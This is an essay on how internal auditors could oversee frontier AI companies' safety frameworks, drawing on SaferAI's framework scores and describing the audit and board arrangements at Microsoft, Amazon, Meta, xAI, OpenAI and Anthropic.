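Most developers have never publicly promised that internal auditors will check compliance with their safety frameworks, so a law requiring such checks would go beyond their public commitments. In a study from the nonprofit SaferAI, published in December 2025 and later revised, Stelling and colleagues scored the frameworks of 12 companies against 65 criteria. A company gets 0% on a criterion it does not mention and 100% if its treatment is exemplary. Firm promises score higher than statements about what a company "may" do.

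### What the frameworks promise

The criteria on risk governance cover who makes and who challenges decisions, as well as audits, board oversight, culture and transparency. The median developer scored 20%, while a company that copied the best-scoring written framework on each criterion would score 75%. Stelling and colleagues suggest that this 55-point gap, the widest in the study, may result from a failure to adopt methods that banks and airlines have used for decades.

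| | Risk governance overall | Internal audit | Board risk committee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 49% | 25% | 25% |
| G42 | 38% | 25% | 10% or less |
| OpenAI | 35% | 0% | 90% |
| Microsoft | 25% | 50% | 10% or less |
| NVIDIA | 23% | 0% | 10% or less |
| Amazon | 21% | 0% | 10% or less |
| Naver | 18% | 0% | 90% |
| xAI | 16% | 10% | 10% or less |
| Meta | 15% | 0% | 10% or less |
| Google DeepMind | 12% | 10% | 10% or less |
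| Magic | 10% | 0% | 10% or less |
| Cohere | 7% | 0% | 10% or less |

Internal audit is an exception to the idea that developers could copy each other, because the best framework scored only 50% on it. G42 promises independent internal audits, but only of whether staff comply with its policy, not of whether its controls work. It scored 90% on external audit for promising one every year. SaferAI helped G42 write its framework. Across developers, promises of external review were more common than promises of internal audit. This may be because companies publish frameworks to reassure outsiders, who gain little from an audit report that only the board will read.

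The scores measure published commitments, so a company with an audit team can still score zero. Amazon has long had internal auditors, but it scored zero because it did not promise in its safety framework to use them.

A good score doesn't prove good practice either. xAI released Grok 4 without a model card, although it had committed to sharing evaluation results. Stelling and colleagues also checked only whether a commitment existed, not its quality, so a company could score well by promising audits and then hiring auditors who don't understand AI. The study covers frameworks from 2025, and Anthropic and OpenAI have since begun or completed major revisions.

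### Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon and Meta

These four companies had internal audit teams long before they published safety frameworks. As listed companies, they must also have an audit committee of independent directors, to which internal auditors normally report. It is much harder to establish whether the auditors examine model safety. The audit plan would show this, but companies rarely publish it. An audit committee's charter is weaker evidence, because even one that allows auditors to examine everything in the company does not show that they have ever looked at a model evaluation.

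Microsoft comes closest to giving an answer, stating that its framework is subject to the company's normal governance procedures, "including independent internal audit". Stelling and colleagues could not tell whether this means auditors assess AI risks and controls or only check that staff followed the procedure. An audit limited to the procedure would not show whether the company's tests could reveal a dangerous ability.

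Microsoft's framework gives named senior executives responsibility for managing these risks, so its auditors would know whom to ask about them. No other framework in the study assigned ownership as clearly.

Google DeepMind refers to reviews by "appropriate corporate governance bodies" but does not name these bodies. They could be committees of directors at its parent company, Alphabet, or groups of executives. The difference would matter to an auditor who found that a team had skipped a test, because a group of executives might include the person who had allowed it.

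Amazon is more specific about who is told when a model exceeds one of the company's thresholds for dangerous abilities. The evaluation team reports the result to the senior vice president in charge of developing the model, the chief security officer and the company's lawyers. All of them are in management, and the senior vice president has the most to lose if the model is delayed. Internal auditors could check that the evaluation team reports every such result, and tell the audit committee about any that never reached the board.

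Amazon's security promises would be the easiest for its auditors to check. The company devotes nearly three pages of its framework to them and names specific encryption standards, which earned it the highest score for protecting models from theft. An ordinary IT auditor could check the servers against those standards without knowing how to evaluate a model.

Meta commits to stopping development if its safeguards fail, but only for a model that would "uniquely enable" one of its threat scenarios. To check whether a model meets that condition, an auditor would have to know what other companies' models can already do. If a rival released a model that could automate a major cyberattack, Meta might no longer have to stop work on a similar one, even though its own model would be just as dangerous as before. Meta also has the problem that its founder and chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, controls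 the board because he holds most of the votes.

Google and Meta promised internal teams under the White House accord. These teams could bring model safety into the work of the companies' auditors, or they could turn out to be second-line teams.

### xAI as part of SpaceX

xAI is now part of SpaceX, the rocket company, which listed its shares in June 2026. The listing means that xAI's parent must have an audit committee, so there is now a body of independent directors to which an auditor could take a finding about xAI's models. But the listing rules do not require the committee to ask for such an audit, and the work of preparing SpaceX's financial controls for the Sarbanes-Oxley Act could easily occupy an audit team for its first year or two.

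xAI's own framework, in the version of August 2025, does not fill the gap. The company promises to review regularly whether it is following the framework, but does not promise that anyone independent will do so. It wrote this before it joined SpaceX, so the framework is no guide to what SpaceX's auditors do now.

Internal auditors should examine changes like those xAI made to its framework. The February 2025 draft set specific thresholds for dangerous abilities and committed xAI to outside testing of its safeguards. In July, xAI released Grok 4, whose results on cybersecurity evaluations exceeded the draft's thresholds. In August, it published the final framework without those thresholds or the testing commitment.

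Stelling and colleagues point out that a company may have good reasons to change its framework, but that outsiders cannot tell whether the reasons are good unless the company explains them. An internal auditor could ask who proposed removing the thresholds, whether that person had seen Grok 4's results, and whether any director knew.

### OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee

OpenAI has the opposite arrangement from Microsoft. It has a strong board committee on safety, but its safety framework doesn't mention internal audit. Under the framework, its Safety and Security Committee can review decisions and demand reports from executives, and the board can reverse the executives' decisions. The committee now belongs to the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that appoints every director of the company, and it holds a veto, according to Fortune (2026).

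If OpenAI's internal auditors found a serious fault in a safety test, this committee would be the obvious body to report it to. Executives could not lawfully ignore its veto, and the Foundation appoints the company's directors. The rest of the Foundation's board is probably the only body within OpenAI that could overrule the committee, for example by changing its members.

The committee's access to information is a weaker point. Its right to demand reports from executives is useful only if it knows what to ask for and the reports are complete. Executives can make decisions without the company's advisory group on safety, and Transluce's report to the committee will cover only alignment evaluations. A chief audit executive who reported directly to the committee could investigate whatever the directors were worried about. OpenAI did not commit to having one in its safety framework, but it may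 have one anyway, since the framework does not fully describe how the company is organised.

Using the veto could also be difficult. According to a paper described in Fortune, the directors who dismissed Sam Altman in 2023 hurt investors and set back the safety mission they were trying to protect. A committee that blocked a popular model would face similar pressure from staff and investors, and would need evidence it could defend.

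### What Anthropic's internal auditors do

Anthropic has a Head of Internal Audit, and its job advertisements describe some of the team's work. *Head of IT SOX*, named after the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, describes a post in charge of controls on the computer systems behind the company's accounts, such as limits on who can change them. *Head of Business Controls* describes a similar post covering processes such as recording revenue and paying suppliers. The person in each post reports to the Head of Internal Audit and informs the board and its audit committee about the company's compliance.

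Neither advertisement mentions model evaluations or the Responsible Scaling Policy. They cover only two jobs, so others on the team may be examining model safety. Anthropic wrote both advertisements while preparing to go public, when a company most urgently needs people who understand financial controls.

The advertisements also raise a question about independence, because each person hired would design controls, put them into practice and then test them. Under the 12-month ban on auditing one's own work, somebody else would have to assess these controls for the board. Anthropic's external auditor will eventually have to do this for the accounts, but no accounting firm has a similar duty to check the company's safety tests. If Anthropic also asked its internal auditors to help design those tests, the board could lose its only independent check on them.

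Anthropic's job advertisements describe two second-line teams that do related work. In the compliance department, the *Compliance Governance & Oversight Lead* will test whether controls work, make sure staff fix any faults, and keep executives and internal audit informed. A security compliance team turns the company's legal, contractual and voluntary obligations into controls, which the team wants to test continuously instead of relying on periodic audits.

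The voluntary obligations could include the security promises in the Responsible Scaling Policy. If so, Anthropic's internal auditors could start from the security team's results, repeat a sample of the tests and look for promises that nobody had turned into a control.

### Reviews of the Responsible Scaling Policy

In the 2025 version of the policy, Anthropic promised that a third party would review its compliance about once a year. It limited these reviews to "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". A reviewer could therefore confirm that Anthropic had tested a model on time and sent the results to the right people, but not judge whether the test was good enough.

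Anthropic also promised internal reviews of compliance and independent validation of its risk assessments, but it didn't assign either to an internal audit function, so Stelling and colleagues gave it 25% on internal audit but 75% on external audit. Employees could anonymously report breaches of the policy to the Responsible Scaling Officer, and Anthropic promised a way to report the officer's own conduct to a director.

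Anthropic has since rewritten the policy, so these promises record what it was willing to commit to in 2025 and are not evidence of what reviewers check now. In version 3.0 it dropped its commitment to pause unilaterally, and it published a long explanation of why. The change makes one part of an auditor's job harder, because an auditor can check from records whether a company paused when its policy required it to, but a policy with fewer fixed triggers leaves more to executives' judgement. The Long-Term Benefit Trust can now request outside reviews of risk reports, which could cover the substance that the old compliance reviews left out.

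### Who chooses Anthropic's directors

Anthropic has an unusual safeguard called the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose five trustees can elect some of the company's directors and have no financial stake in it. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must weigh a public mission alongside profit. Anthropic says this legal form lets directors consider the public interest but does not make them answer to anyone for doing so, which is why it gave the trustees this power.

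Anthropic's October 2026 prospectus shows the extent of this power. La Nación's *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* describes a board of seven. The trust elects three directors. Other shareholders elect three more, and in those elections the seven co-founders have 50.1% of the votes through a single special share. Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live* points out that any four of the founders can decide how to vote that share. The trust nominates the seventh director, but the board's nominating committee, which the founders will probably control, must consent to that person's appointment or removal.

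Because the trust can formally elect a majority of the board, Nasdaq classes Anthropic as a "controlled company" and exempts it from some rules on independent directors. The company has used the exemption to put Daniela Amodei, its president and a co-founder, on the nominating committee, according to a Reuters report carried by KSL. The trust's power over the board therefore allows a founder to sit on the committee that can block the trust's choice of seventh director.

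Anthropic says it will use the exemption only for that committee, according to International Business Times' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident*, so its audit committee must still meet Nasdaq's normal independence standard.

In April 2026 Anthropic announced that directors appointed by the trust had become a majority. Kingston, a business ethics professor, asked in an online discussion whether the trust really elects a majority and answered "Kinda". That answer seems about right, given the conditions on the seventh seat.

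The founders' special share will disappear after a 450-day transition, which begins once the company that holds the share has had fewer than three founders in it for 90 consecutive days. Shareholders will then elect the directors outside the trust's control without a founders' majority. The board will also divide into three groups with staggered three-year terms. Staggered terms would make it harder for investors to punish a director who had delayed a profitable model because of an audit, but they would also slow the replacement of a director who ignored an audit.

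### Where a safety finding would go at Anthropic

If Anthropic's internal auditors found that staff had released a model without a test the Responsible Scaling Policy required, the Head of Internal Audit would presumably report it to the audit committee, which already receives the team's reports on financial controls. But the finding would be closer to the subject of the board's safety and risk committee, whose members are Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official.

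Each committee might assume the other was dealing with the problem. Anthropic could prevent this by sending every safety finding to both committees and making one responsible for checking that the problem was fixed. The auditors could also go to Reed Hastings, the lead independent director, if neither committee acted.

If the safety committee wanted to withdraw the model and the chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused, the full board would normally have to settle the matter, with four of seven votes needed. If the three directors elected by the trust supported the committee and the three elected by other shareholders supported Amodei, the decision would fall to the seventh, who would have joined the board with the approval of both the trust and the nominating committee. This is a reasonable way to choose a mediator, but it doesn't assure an auditor that there would be a majority against the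 founders.

The trust could not settle the dispute itself. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* explains that the trust cannot dismiss the chief executive. It can act only through the directors it elects. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor quoted by La Nación, says the trust cannot determine directors' everyday decisions. If they ignored a safety finding, the trust would have to remove them, and it might be unable to remove a majority. Customers could have been using the model for months by then.

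The founders can also overrule the trust if enough employees agree with them, according to thezvi's close reading of the prospectus. Employees vote on such special matters through a separate class of shares, which Anthropic allocates largely according to how much stock they have pledged to charity. A vote to overrule the trust would be much more conspicuous than an executive's decision to shelve an audit report, so it is more useful to the founders as a last resort than as a way to deal with a single finding.

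Who has the final say at Anthropic therefore depends on who is on each side of a dispute. Directors could overrule executives, but the founders, who include the chief executive and the president, have a majority of the votes for three board seats and strongly influence the choice of the seventh. Jared Kaplan, who took charge of the Responsible Scaling Policy in 2024, is also a founder, so an auditor who criticised how Anthropic had applied that policy could be criticising one of the seven people who control the founders' share. The auditor would be in a stronger position than at a company whose founders chose the whole board, but would still need to persuade at least one director whom the founders had accepted.

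The trustees would also have to understand the finding. Thezvi thinks the trust looks more like a body for good governance than one for AI safety. Such a body could easily see why a missing test matters, but it would need more help if the auditors reported that a test staff had run was too weak to catch a dangerous model. Anthropic could let the trust request an outside review of a disputed audit finding, as the trust can for a risk report.
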